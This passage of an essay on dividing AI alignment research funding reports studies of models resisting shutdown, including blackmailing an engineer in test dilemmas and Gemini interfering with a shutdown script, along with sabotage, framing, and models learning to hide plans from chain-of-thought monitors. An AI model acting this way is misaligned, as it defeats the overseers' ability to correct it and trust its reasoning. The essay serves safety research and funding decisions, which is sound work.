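There is now experimental evidence on the condition that affects six of the seven methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This training had been enough for chatbots, but it was not enough once models acted as agents that could read emails and take actions.

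The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the assistant always declined to do the harmful thing. This reduced average misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this data brought it to about 1%.

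Training on examples close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. The training and the test can therefore fail together, because the training doesn't carry over to new situations and its resemblance to the test keeps the test from revealing this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

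A very different kind of data worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Although the assistant no longer faced temptation itself, this training achieved the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it gave the best overall result on a broader alignment assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Those gains persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to teach harmlessness.

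In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. However, relying on AI to produce training data can also introduce a shared blind spot. Selecting examples with the model that scored answers during Anthropic's ordinary training gave worse results than simply checking that the assistant had behaved well. The researchers believe the scoring model, like Claude, was poor at judging how the assistant should behave in these situations. A second AI grader built in the same way might well have made the same mistakes.

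These results suggest that researchers can make alignment training less likely to generalise poorly, but don't show by how much. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. They also don't expect these techniques to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed graders. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, so the problem remains despite this progress.

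### Whether monitors can read a model's reasoning

Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several competing AI companies and other organisations had already called such monitoring a fragile opportunity for safety.

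The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is only one kind of evidence, but several methods use it. Monitors use it to stop an agent before it does harm, and testers use it to learn whether a model behaved well for the right reasons. Investigators used it to find out why Gemini had interfered with a shutdown script. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core part of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

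Written reasoning can stop being useful for monitoring if a model can do hard tasks without it or can control what the text reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning and that training after the initial stage made them worse at it, which is good for monitoring. The November study, however, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control.

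The same study found that models became better at reasoning without writing as their initial training improved. The usual measure of that training is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next))

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Developers work hard to reduce perplexity because doing so makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that lower perplexity goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning, and asked all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect.

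OpenAI cautions that both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, because a model that could hide a plan might still write it down. It still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. UK AISI, which tests models before their release, reached a similar view from its own results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

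The probability of this shared condition appears to be rising because of ordinary work to build better models. A developer could try to slow the trend by avoiding certain architectures or kinds of training data, but the resulting models would perform worse, a loss known as a safety tax. More capable models also produce work that people find harder to judge, which may weaken both training on human feedback and the monitoring meant to catch that training's failures.

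Training might instead make the reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning helps to predict its output. They measure this with mutual information:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

Their method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, since that reward could teach it to write whatever the monitor approves. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. It is less clear whether the training would work on a much more capable model that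 barely needs to write out its reasoning. If it did, it would reduce c, which can help as much as adding an immune method.

### Adding shared conditions to the table

A funder can start with the one threat whose research it is about to fund. The project form includes the question "What must be true?", and reversing each answer gives a possible failure condition. For example, "The model writes down its plans" becomes "the model can plan without writing". Researchers in different fields may describe the same condition in different words, so someone has to merge the duplicates before counting anything.

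The next step is to judge whether each condition would defeat a method, weaken it or leave it unaffected, and to record where nobody knows. Each judgement needs a reason and, where possible, an experiment. At least two people should make the judgements separately, including someone who doesn't work on the method, since researchers may overlook assumptions that everyone in their field shares. The table below is a first attempt for sabotage by an AI agent.

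| Method | Good behaviour in training does not carry over | The model can plan without writing | The model recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ethical reasoning | Defeated | Unaffected | Unknown |
| Behavioural tests before release | Weakened, especially if the tests resemble the training | Weakened, because testers can't see why the model behaved well | Defeated, unless testers can suppress the recognition |
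| A monitor that reads written reasoning | Unaffected | Defeated | Unaffected |
| Limits on the agent's permissions | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The last row shows no weaknesses only because none of these conditions was chosen to test permission limits. A capable agent might find a way around the limits, or a developer might relax them because they prevent useful work. When a method has no weaknesses in such a table, the list of conditions is probably incomplete. Limited model capability also belongs on the list because it currently helps every method. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave it as the main reason that the present risk from Anthropic's models is low.

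Researchers can test some of these judgements by creating the condition on purpose. They need to do this when the condition hasn't arisen yet, because ordinary test cases can't reveal it. They could train one model to hide its plans and another to behave well only in tests, then run every method on the same cases and record which methods fail together. Suppose that two monitors each miss 20 of 200 attempts at sabotage. If their failures were independent, both would miss about 2 of the same attempts. If both miss the same 12, they probably share a weakness, which researchers can look for in those cases.

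The funder can then put a rough range on the probability of each important condition and compare the available grants. It could support a method that the condition doesn't affect, even if that method is unreliable in other ways, or research that makes the condition less likely, such as work on generalisation or readable reasoning. It could also keep an alternative method in reserve, but this helps only if someone notices in time that the condition holds. For readable reasoning, developers could measure how hard a task each new model can complete without writing out its reasoning, and agree in advance on the result at which they would stop counting the reasoning monitor as a layer of protection.

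## Dividing a budget among methods and threats

A funder may know what each method is supposed to do, how much work it already receives and which methods share a weakness, and still not know how much money to give each one. Ranking the methods and funding only the best usually works badly because research has diminishing returns. The first grants in an area go to its most promising projects and most capable people, and later grants go to weaker ones, so at some point the next million dollars does more good in the second-best area.

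### Why fund more than the favourite

Uncertainty is another reason to spread money. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells a 1961 example by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. It can build and test prototypes of several designs at once, at $10 million and 20 months each. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Developing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while developing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. After the tests, the air force develops one design, choosing a good one if it has any.

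| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million in expected development costs, more than the prototype costs. The third costs more than it saves, but it is worth building if the air force would pay $1 million to save a month.

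*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that developing several approaches in parallel suits the US Air Force when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment research fits the first two conditions well. The third is harder to judge, because a pilot project is cheap but may not reveal which method will work on future models.

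Methods that look best early on sometimes fail. During the Second World War, US officials initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb. According to Scherer, their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered gaseous diffusion and centrifuges the best. Diffusion helped to produce the material for the Hiroshima bomb, but the centrifuges proved too difficult to develop, and officials cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942.

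Spreading a budget across several methods can be right even when everyone correctly agrees on which one is most likely to work. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), a philosopher's account of how scientists should divide their efforts, describes chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or they can guess and build models. X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and if X-rays fail for this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

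Kitcher gives each method a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

chance that a method succeeds = P × (1 − e^(−n/k))

Here n is the number of researchers, P is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly the method responds to effort. With k researchers, the method reaches about 63% of its potential. If the two methods can't both work, the best number of researchers for the first is:

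n = N/2 + (k/2) × ln(P₁/P₂)

Suppose the total number of researchers, N, is 100, k is 50 for both methods, and P is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.25 for models. Putting everyone on X-rays gives a 43% chance of success. Under Kitcher's formula, 67 researchers work on X-rays and 33 on models, which raises the chance to 49%. With these values of N and k, the community should put everyone on X-rays only if P for X-rays is more than about seven times P for models.

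Researchers might not reach this split on their own. If each one picks the method most likely to work, they will all pick X-rays. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants a prize has a reason to join a less crowded method. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance at the prize, researchers settle at 91 on X-rays and 9 on models, for a 46% chance of success. Personal incentives close only about half the gap, and a funder could close the rest.

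Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, for which progress follows a second curve that rises slowly at first, speeds up, and then levels off. If such a method needs 40 researchers to reach its full potential, 10 achieve only 16% of it and 20 achieve half. Spreading people thinly over several such methods wastes most of their effort. When one method could absorb the entire workforce before its progress levels off, Kitcher finds that everyone should work on the most promising one. Before using the first curve, a funder therefore needs to ask whether a small programme could produce anything useful.

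### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among three methods: interpretability, scalable oversight and multi-agent research. The funder has estimated the expected harm from each of three threats (its probability times its severity) and scaled the estimates to add up to 100. The percentages show how much of each harm a method would remove if it succeeded. All these numbers are invented.

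| Threat | Expected harm | Interpretability | Oversight | Multi-agent research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by a model | 50 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Misuse | 30 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Interacting AI systems | 20 | 0% | 10% | 50% |

For the chance of success, the example uses Kitcher's first curve with unlimited effort guaranteeing success:

chance of success = 1 − e^(−x/k)

Here x is the money spent in millions of dollars, and k is 50 for interpretability and oversight and 20 for multi-agent research, a smaller field where a modest sum might go further. Spending $50 million on interpretability gives it a 63% chance of success, and a second $50 million raises that only to 86%.

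When two methods address the same threat, the shares they leave behind multiply. If interpretability and oversight both succeed against deception, for example, the remaining harm is 50 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18. Writing a, b and c for the three methods' chances of success, in the order of the table, the expected harm that remains is:

50(1 − 0.4a)(1 − 0.4b) + 30(1 − 0.1a) + 20(1 − 0.1b)(1 − 0.5c)

The funder first considers splitting the money equally between interpretability and oversight, because both address the largest threat. It then compares that split with moving $20 million to multi-agent research.

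| Expected harm remaining | No research | Split 50/50/0 | Split 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 50 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| Misuse | 30 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Interacting systems | 20 | 18.7 | 12.9 |
| Total | 100 | 74.8 | 71.7 |

(Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the rows because of rounding.)

The second split leaves more harm from deception but less harm overall. After the first split, another million dollars for interpretability would remove about 0.13 units of harm, while the first million for multi-agent research would remove 0.47. After the second split, another million would remove between 0.15 and 0.17 units whichever method received it, so moving money between methods would gain little. The best possible split, roughly 42/37/21, leaves 71.6 units of harm, compared with 71.7 for the second split.

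So far, we have assumed that interpretability and oversight fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of a condition that makes both fail against deception, such as a model being able to hide its aims from its overseers and from tools that examine its internal activity. The first split then leaves 81.4 units of harm and the second leaves 77.6. The second split's advantage grows from 3.1 to 3.8 units because it moves money to a method that the condition doesn't affect. A 35/35/30 split would leave slightly less harm, at 77.4 units.

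None of the three methods does much about misuse, so no division of the money among them can reduce it much. Even if interpretability were certain to succeed, expected harm from misuse would fall only from 30 to 27. The list of methods leaves out refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions. Suppose the funder adds a fourth method that could remove 40% of misuse, with k at 30, and pays for it by taking a fifth of each existing budget in the 40/40/20 split. Total expected harm falls from 71.7 to 69.7, and most of that reduction is in harm from misuse.

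The calculation also assumes that no one else funds this work. If others already spend $100 million on interpretability, the next million raises its chance of success by only about 14% as much as the first million did. The funder should therefore start each curve at the field's current spending, which can be estimated from staff numbers. The funder could also measure x in years of senior researchers' time, if Nanda is right that their time is scarcer than money.

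### Changing one guess

The case for 40/40/20 depends heavily on the guess that multi-agent research would remove half the harm from interacting systems. If the true figure were 24%, the two splits would be almost tied. The table shows the results at 20% and includes a compromise split that gives multi-agent research $10 million.

| Split | Remaining harm if multi-agent research removes 50% | Remaining harm if it removes 20% |
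|---|---|---|
| 50/50/0 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| 45/45/10 | 72.4 | 74.6 |
| 40/40/20 | 71.7 | 75.3 |

The best split depends on this one guess, and nobody has good evidence for either value. But wrongly giving multi-agent research nothing does more harm than wrongly funding it. Compared with a 50/50/0 split, giving it $20 million loses 0.5 units if it turns out to be weak and gains 3.1 if it turns out to be strong. The case for giving it some money is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular amount.

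The guess about k matters too. If multi-agent research responded to money as slowly as the other two methods, with k at 50, the 40/40/20 split would leave 74.5, almost the same as 50/50/0. If multi-agent research needed a critical mass, the 40/40/20 split might pay for a programme too small to achieve anything. A funder who is unsure could ask researchers in the field for the smallest programme they think would be useful, then compare funding it with spending nothing on multi-agent research.

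### How vaccine funders handled correlated chances

Governments faced a similar problem in 2020, when they had many vaccine candidates with uncertain chances of success, and candidates that used the same technology might fail together. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, planned to support two candidates for each of four technologies. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, told the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that this hedged against failure, delay and poor execution. General Perna, who ran its operations, told the US Senate in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021) that the variety would also let officials choose the best vaccine for each age group.

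The programme announced support for six vaccine candidates based on three technologies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that two of the three technologies had never been used in a licensed vaccine. One of those two was messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives cells instructions for making part of the virus. By the end of January 2021, five of the six candidates had reached final-stage trials and regulators had authorised two, both mRNA vaccines, for emergency use.

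Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) built a mathematical model of the same choice in *Preparing for a Pandemic*. In their model, a candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels:

chance of success = (a vaccine is possible) × (the technology works) × (the subtype works) × (the candidate works)

If a technology fails, all the candidates that use it fail, so the formula treats their outcomes as correlated. In August 2020, the team set the first factor at 0.9 and the third at 0.8. It set the second at 0.8 for established technologies and 0.6 for mRNA. The fourth ranged from 0.14 for candidates not yet in human trials to 0.5 for those in the final stage of testing.

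With these guesses, a final-stage candidate has a 28.8% chance of success if it uses an established technology and 21.6% if it uses mRNA. The table compares three possible pairs. Viral vectors are harmless viruses that carry genetic instructions, and protein vaccines contain a piece of the target virus.

| Two final-stage candidates | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Two viral-vector vaccines of the same subtype | 43.2% |
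| One viral-vector vaccine and one mRNA vaccine | 43.5% |
| One viral-vector vaccine and one protein vaccine | 48.4% |

The mRNA candidate is clearly less likely to succeed by itself, but funding it alongside the first vaccine is as useful as funding a second viral-vector candidate of the same subtype. A funder who ranked candidates by their separate chances of success would miss this, and the same problem arises with alignment methods that share a weakness.

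In the model, the best plan for the United States was to invest in 27 vaccine candidates, with more manufacturing capacity for those more likely to succeed. Additional spending also had diminishing returns. For the world as a whole, half the ideal budget would have brought expected benefits of $109 per person, compared with $137 for the full budget. The first few candidates did most to raise the chance of having any vaccine, and each doubling of capacity saved less time than the one before.

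Ahuja and colleagues then varied their guesses. Raising the chance that mRNA worked from 0.6 to 0.8 barely changed the results. Making candidates within a subtype more likely to fail together increased the recommended number of candidates for the United States from 27 to 30. In every version, a rich country should back many candidates, so this conclusion didn't depend on getting any single probability right.

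The team had expected several failures, but by January 2021 only one vaccine with substantial investment had definitely failed. They acknowledge that they may have been lucky, or may have underestimated the chances of success or how strongly those chances were correlated. So many candidates worked that spreading the money had not been critical by then, though a government choosing in mid-2020 couldn't have known that so many would work.

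Dividing a budget is harder for alignment funders than it was for vaccine funders. A large trial showed fairly clearly whether a vaccine worked, and a few successful vaccines were enough. An alignment method may pass every test on current models and fail on later ones, and most methods would remove only part of a threat. Alignment funders can copy the structure of the vaccine model, but they will probably learn more slowly which methods work.

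### Forecasts and the value of slow research

Research that arrives after the danger can't prevent it, so the allocation depends on forecasts of AI progress, which differ by decades. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) said 2047.

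Part of the disagreement is about which milestone to forecast. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it can do every office job. A funder should choose the milestone that matters for each threat. A model able to sabotage its developer's research could be dangerous once AI can replace the best researchers, while some harms from interacting AI systems may require AI to be widespread in the economy.

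A simple adjustment is to multiply a method's effect by the chance that its results arrive in time. Suppose the funder thinks multi-agent research will take ten years and has an even chance of being too late. Its expected reduction then falls from 50% to 25%. The 40/40/20 split now leaves 74.7 units of harm, compared with 74.8 for 50/50/0, so it loses almost all its advantage. A funder who trusts the longest forecasts would keep the original 50%, while one who trusts the shortest would give multi-agent research little unless it could produce something within a year or two.

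Most funders will be somewhere in between, and they can use different forecasts to fund different methods. Quick projects are useful mainly if the danger comes soon, and slow ones mainly if it comes late. Funders should also often revise how much weight they give each forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes one forecaster's estimate of when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

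Forecasts also affect whether to fund approaches in parallel or one after another. Scherer points out that Nelson compared only parallel strategies. In the fighter example, the air force could build one prototype and start a second only if the first is poor. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel strategies, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. The sequence is better than two parallel prototypes only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. A month is worth more when the danger might arrive sooner, which strengthens the case for funding approaches in parallel.

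A funder can also combine the two strategies. Scherer describes a case in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six rounds. The cheapest plan is to start 6 projects in the first round and gradually increase the number to 17 in the last, stopping as soon as one succeeds. The case for starting small is stronger if the funder also learns something from early projects about later ones.

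### When a method becomes cheaper

AI progress can reduce the time available for research, but it can also make research cheaper. The clearest example is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that software has a stated property and a computer checks the proof. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

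In the worked example, a method that becomes cheaper has a smaller k. If k fell from 50 to 10, spending $10 million on the method would give a 63% chance of success instead of 18%. A funder that rejected a method two years ago because it needed too many expert hours should therefore redo the calculation.

The lower cost applies to only some cells in the method's row. Verified software should be harder to break into, which helps against cyberattacks by criminals and against a misaligned AI trying to escape through a software flaw. For these uses, the funder can reduce k with some confidence. But to prove that a neural network has acceptable aims, somebody would first have to state mathematically what "acceptable" means, and cheaper proofs don't remove that obstacle.

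### Dividing computing power inside a company

An AI company has to divide both its money and its computing power, and safety projects compete for them with the company's other work as well as with each other. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a company divides its computing power. The model covers 18 months, from when AI can take over coding to when it surpasses the top human experts. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing power for research that makes its AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. During this period, more capable AI brings a greater risk that people permanently lose control of it.

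Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk:

risk at any moment = risk without that knowledge × e^(−knowledge)

Knowledge gained early therefore protects for longer, and Gan finds that under the main assumptions a company should do more of its extra safety research near the start of the period. Returns diminish here too, since doubling the share of computing power for safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for example from studying models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the share.

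Taking computing power from customers reduces the services they receive but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also delays the benefits of better models. Gan compares how much each option reduces risk for the same loss of services. Taking computing power from customers reduces risk more if they would receive more than about 63.5% of it once the period ends. Otherwise, capability research should contribute as well. The result also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the company's computing power. Gan cites 2026 accounts in which one leading company spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than paying customers. On those figures, taking computing power from capability research would reduce risk more for the same loss of services.

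In the main scenario, the company gives up 11.5% of the services customers would otherwise have received during the period and spends the extra safety effort early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

These numbers are not estimates of the actual risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that figure to 40%, so much of the result was assumed. The paper also treats safety research as a single activity, so it can help a company decide how much to do and when, but not whether to give the next chips to interpretability or oversight. A company could use Gan's approach to set the total and a method-threat table to divide it.

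### Whether invented numbers mislead

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows whether interpretability would remove 40% of the harm from deception, and that putting the guess into a formula makes it look like knowledge. A figure such as 71.7 is easy to quote and hard to dispute, especially for people who didn't help choose the inputs. Researchers who estimate the effect of their own method have a reason to overestimate its benefits. Threats that are hard to quantify may be left out of the calculation.

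But a funder who refuses to write numbers down still has to divide the money, and any split implies some numbers. Given the other guesses in the example, 50/50/0 makes sense only if multi-agent research would remove less than about 13% of the harm from interacting systems. We can ask a funder who prefers that split whether it believes this. Working backwards from the split doesn't require confidence in the 50% figure, and it may show that the funder hadn't thought about the third method.

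Kitcher faced the same objection, since real scientists don't know the probability that a method will succeed with a given number of people. He replied that they do have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded or will get nowhere without more people, and that exact probabilities are an idealisation of such judgements. This reply supports spreading effort in general better than it supports any particular split. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model, and Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative in which scientists don't know at first how much each approach will yield and find out by exploring. If that is closer to the truth, a funder should spend part of its budget on small projects meant mainly to improve its guesses about what each approach will yield.

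A sensible compromise is to get independent estimates, as for shared conditions, and to publish each guess as a range with a reason. The funder then repeats the calculation with different values from the ranges and acts only on conclusions that hold for most of them. In the worked example, the funder can still conclude that multi-agent research should get some money and that the list needs a method aimed at misuse. Whether multi-agent research should get $10 million or $20 million depends too much on the values chosen, so the funder can decide that on other grounds, such as which teams are available.

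### The same sum for one researcher

One researcher's work barely changes a method's chance of success, so a researcher choosing between methods needs to compare only how much good the next unit of effort would do in each. In the worked example, the next unit does about three and a half times as much good in multi-agent research as in interpretability if the field has divided its effort 50/50/0, and almost the same amount in each if the division is 40/40/20.

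The researcher then has to allow for the time lost to changing fields. Suppose an interpretability researcher would spend two of the next five years retraining. Only 60% of that period would be productive, so in the first case the advantage of moving falls from about 3.5 times to about 2.1 times, and moving still looks worthwhile. In the second case, the researcher would achieve only about 60% as much by moving as by staying, so staying is better. These figures would differ for someone unusually good at interpretability or bored by it.

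Staying in interpretability but switching to misuse would avoid the retraining. The example assumes interpretability would remove only 10% of misuse, but that is a guess about the whole field, and a researcher with a specific project can estimate that project's effect instead.

A method that needs a critical mass of researchers is a risky choice for someone who switches to it alone. Kitcher noticed that a single scientist who leaves a popular method may contribute too little to make the alternative worthwhile, even when the community would benefit if several switched together. His solution was for the head of a laboratory to switch and bring the whole group. A researcher without a laboratory could look for an existing team to join, or ask a funder whether it would support several people at once.

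## Lessons from medical research, which is funded by disease and reviewed by discipline

Medical research has the same mismatch between problems and methods as alignment research, but on a much larger scale and with decades of records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest funder of medical research, and in 2008 it paid for 28% of such research in the United States. Most of its 27 institutes and centres deal with a disease, such as cancer, or a body system, such as the heart, lungs and blood. Congress gives each institute its own budget, so funding is divided by disease.

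Scientists judge most proposals in standing committees called study sections, each covering a scientific topic such as cell signalling or behavioural genetics. There are about 180 of them, according to *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019). One study section may review proposals on cancer, diabetes and heart disease in the same round, and the cancer institute funds proposals from many study sections. The institutes are therefore like the columns of a method-threat table, with the study sections as its rows. NIH records both for every grant, so economists can see how much money went to each combination and look for what it produced.

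### How one body scores a grant and another pays for it

In the period Azoulay and colleagues studied, 1980 to 2005, each application went to one study section and one institute. The study section gave it a raw score from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), which NIH turned into a rank among all the applications that study section had reviewed. The institute then funded its own applications in order of rank, best first, until its money ran out. The worst rank it could afford was its payline.

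An invented example shows the effect. Three researchers apply to the cancer institute, which has money for two grants.

| Application | Study section | Raw score | Rank in its study section | Place in the institute's queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cell signalling | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Tumour physiology | 1.9 | 3 | 2 |
| C | Cell signalling | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |

The institute funds B and rejects C, although C has the better raw score. C ranks lower because the cell signalling committee had five stronger applications, some of which may have had nothing to do with cancer. Using ranks stops a committee from winning more money by marking generously, but it also penalises fields with many good proposals. A report that NIH commissioned in 2000 said that too much of the best science was competing with itself.

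The rule also made it hard to direct money to one discipline's work on one disease. To pay for its 20 best applications in cell signalling, the cancer institute would first have had to pay for the top 19 from every other study section. It could avoid this by funding an application out of order or by inviting applications on a stated topic, but these were exceptions.

An alignment funder that copied this rule would preserve the present distribution of researchers. Suppose an interpretability panel receives 200 proposals, a multi-agent panel receives 20, and the funder pays for the best fifth of each. Interpretability gets 40 grants and multi-agent research gets four, regardless of how serious the funder thinks each threat is.

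NIH (2025) has since changed how it makes funding decisions. From January 2026, institutes weigh reviewers' scores against health priorities, scientific opportunities, workforce needs and available money. They may no longer use paylines, and their directors make the final decision, though NIH (2026) says many institutes already worked this way. Directors now have more freedom to fill a gap, but applicants find it harder to predict from their scores whether they will be funded.

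Review has moved further towards organisation by discipline. Until 2025, the NIH's institutes ran their own reviews for 23% of applications, as Jacobson (2026) explains in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*. A central office now handles all of them and is setting up 52 new study sections that group topics scientifically.

The same office has tried to correct reviewers' tendency to base the overall score mainly on the proposed approach. In its analysis of 10,593 applications, when the score for approach improved by one standard deviation, the overall score improved by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the significance of the problem and 0.09 for innovation. NIH then merged significance and innovation into one score for importance, and told reviewers that the overall score could be no better than the importance score. In the first round under the new rules, the corresponding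 figures were 0.46 for importance and 0.56 for rigour and feasibility.

These figures show that reviewers changed how they score, but not that NIH now funds better research. Still, an alignment funder whose reviewers all specialise in one method could expect a similar bias towards technique, and this kind of cap is very easy to try.

### What money for one disease produced

The effect of NIH funding is hard to measure because public and private funders tend to back the same promising ideas. After the success of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that grew out of research on cell signalling, governments and companies had good reason to spend more in that area. Patents might then have risen even if the public money had achieved nothing.

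Azoulay and colleagues addressed this by studying small research areas, each combining a disease, a science and a year, such as cancer research that the cell signalling committee reviewed in 1995. Their 153,076 grants fell into 14,085 of these areas, which averaged 11 grants and $41 million each when weighted by size. Only about 5% of the possible combinations contained any grants, and many of the rest were empty because the disease and the science had no sensible connection. Most blanks in a method-threat table may be harmless for the same reason.

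The team then looked for differences in funding that were close to random. They took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's payline, a narrow band, since a typical institute received about 750 a year. Applications this close to the line should be of similar quality, so an area could expect to win about half of those it had there. Any difference was a windfall:

windfall = money received near the payline − (half the applications near the payline × average grant)

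In the team's illustration, cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer applications near the funding line, with the same average scores, and every grant is worth $2 million. Each area's expected funding is $5 million. Because of how the applications rank, cell signalling wins two grants and tumour physiology wins three, which leaves cell signalling $1 million below its expected funding and tumour physiology $1 million above. The team could then see whether areas with windfalls went on to produce more patents.

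Two checks supported treating the windfalls as random. An area's windfall in one year didn't predict its funding in the year before or after. Among funded grants near the line, better-ranked ones didn't produce noticeably more papers or patents.

The team connected grants with patents by finding papers that acknowledged each grant, adding other papers on similar subjects, and counting private companies' patents that cited any of them. They included the similar papers because public money might replace research that companies would have paid for anyway, in which case the total number of patents in the area wouldn't rise.

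An extra $10 million in public funding produced about 2.7 more private patents, or one for every two to three grants. The standard error was 1.37, which gives a 95% range from about zero to 5.3. An ordinary comparison, which used all differences in funding and the same controls, gave 3.6, with a range from 2.0 to 5.2. The evidence that public money increases patenting is therefore fairly good, but the estimate is too imprecise to use for budgeting.

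#### Patents for other diseases

About half of the benefit went to diseases other than the one being funded. In the estimate based on windfalls, $10 million produced 1.4 patents for the same disease and 2.2 for others. The ordinary comparison gave 2.7 and 2.3. The two categories overlap, so they don't add up to the totals. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute that pays for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which may also help people who study ageing or how tissue regrows. Judging that grant only by new cancer treatments would miss any such benefit.

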